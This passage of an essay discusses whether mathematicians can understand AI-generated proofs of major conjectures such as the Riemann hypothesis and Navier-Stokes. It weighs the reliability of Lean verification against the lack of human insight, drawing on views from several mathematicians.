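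William Thurston had made a similar point about an older proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check a large number of cases and prove that four colours are enough for any map. In his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), Thurston wrote that the proof was controversial because people wanted to understand why the result was true, which they couldn't learn from a long list of cases. He thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the result.

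Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, is more hopeful. He wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, an October 2026 blog post, that the ideas in the new proofs would be fruitful once people understood them. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge on similar grounds. He compared the proof to a volume found in a library that holds every possible book, and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." But Brian Conrad of Stanford University found it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand.

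The Navier-Stokes proof is the best evidence so far for Aaronson's side. It contained an idea that people could explain in ordinary terms, simplify and build on, and they did so within about two months. But it was the most famous result of the year, and it attracted some of the best people in the field. Two people who spent two months on each of the 372 problems in the October release would need 62 years. Many of those papers will be easier than the Navier-Stokes proof, and many pairs of people could work at once. But they would need a reason to do this work, and mathematicians build careers on new results. Rewriting a proof without claiming any original contribution earns them less credit than it should.

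Some of the new proofs may contain no idea worth the effort of understanding them. Alpöge has said that his code "is full of garbage", and he expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. If so, people may eventually understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true without ever understanding his proof. The proof would still have helped them by showing that there was a reason to find.

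Mathematicians have long accepted proofs that hardly anyone follows. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, said in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part. "Nobody understands the whole thing. And that's fine," he said. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, runs to more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred mathematicians. Its organisers considered it finished in the early 1980s, but a large gap remained until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it with about 1,200 pages of new proof. Checking the proof in Lean would have exposed the gap at once. Machine proofs with Lean certificates are therefore more reliably correct than some of the most celebrated human proofs.

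They are worse off when it comes to understanding. Each part of the classification had an author who knew why it worked, and a reader who got stuck could write to him. Nobody can answer such a letter about the steps that Claude supplied. A reader could ask Claude, and this may be more useful than asking it how it found a rhyme, because an explanation of a proof only has to be right about the mathematics, even if it doesn't match the process that produced the proof. A mathematician can test the explanation by working through the argument.

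People could also leave the understanding to machines. Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems* quotes Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, as saying on the day of the Navier-Stokes announcement that the "flickering dream" of a human role in mathematics "isn't completely killed off by this". If a model can use a theorem whenever someone needs it, the practical benefits don't depend on anyone knowing why the theorem is true. Something like this may already be happening. One paper in the October release claims that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof relies on two other new results from the same release, both unconfirmed.

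Building on one's own earlier theorems comes close to using a theory in a new context, which Krenn and colleagues counted as a sign of understanding in a machine. But people often cite theorems they couldn't prove or explain, so citation alone is weak evidence of understanding. If either of the two supporting results turns out to be false, somebody will have to understand the proof well enough to say whether it still works without that result.
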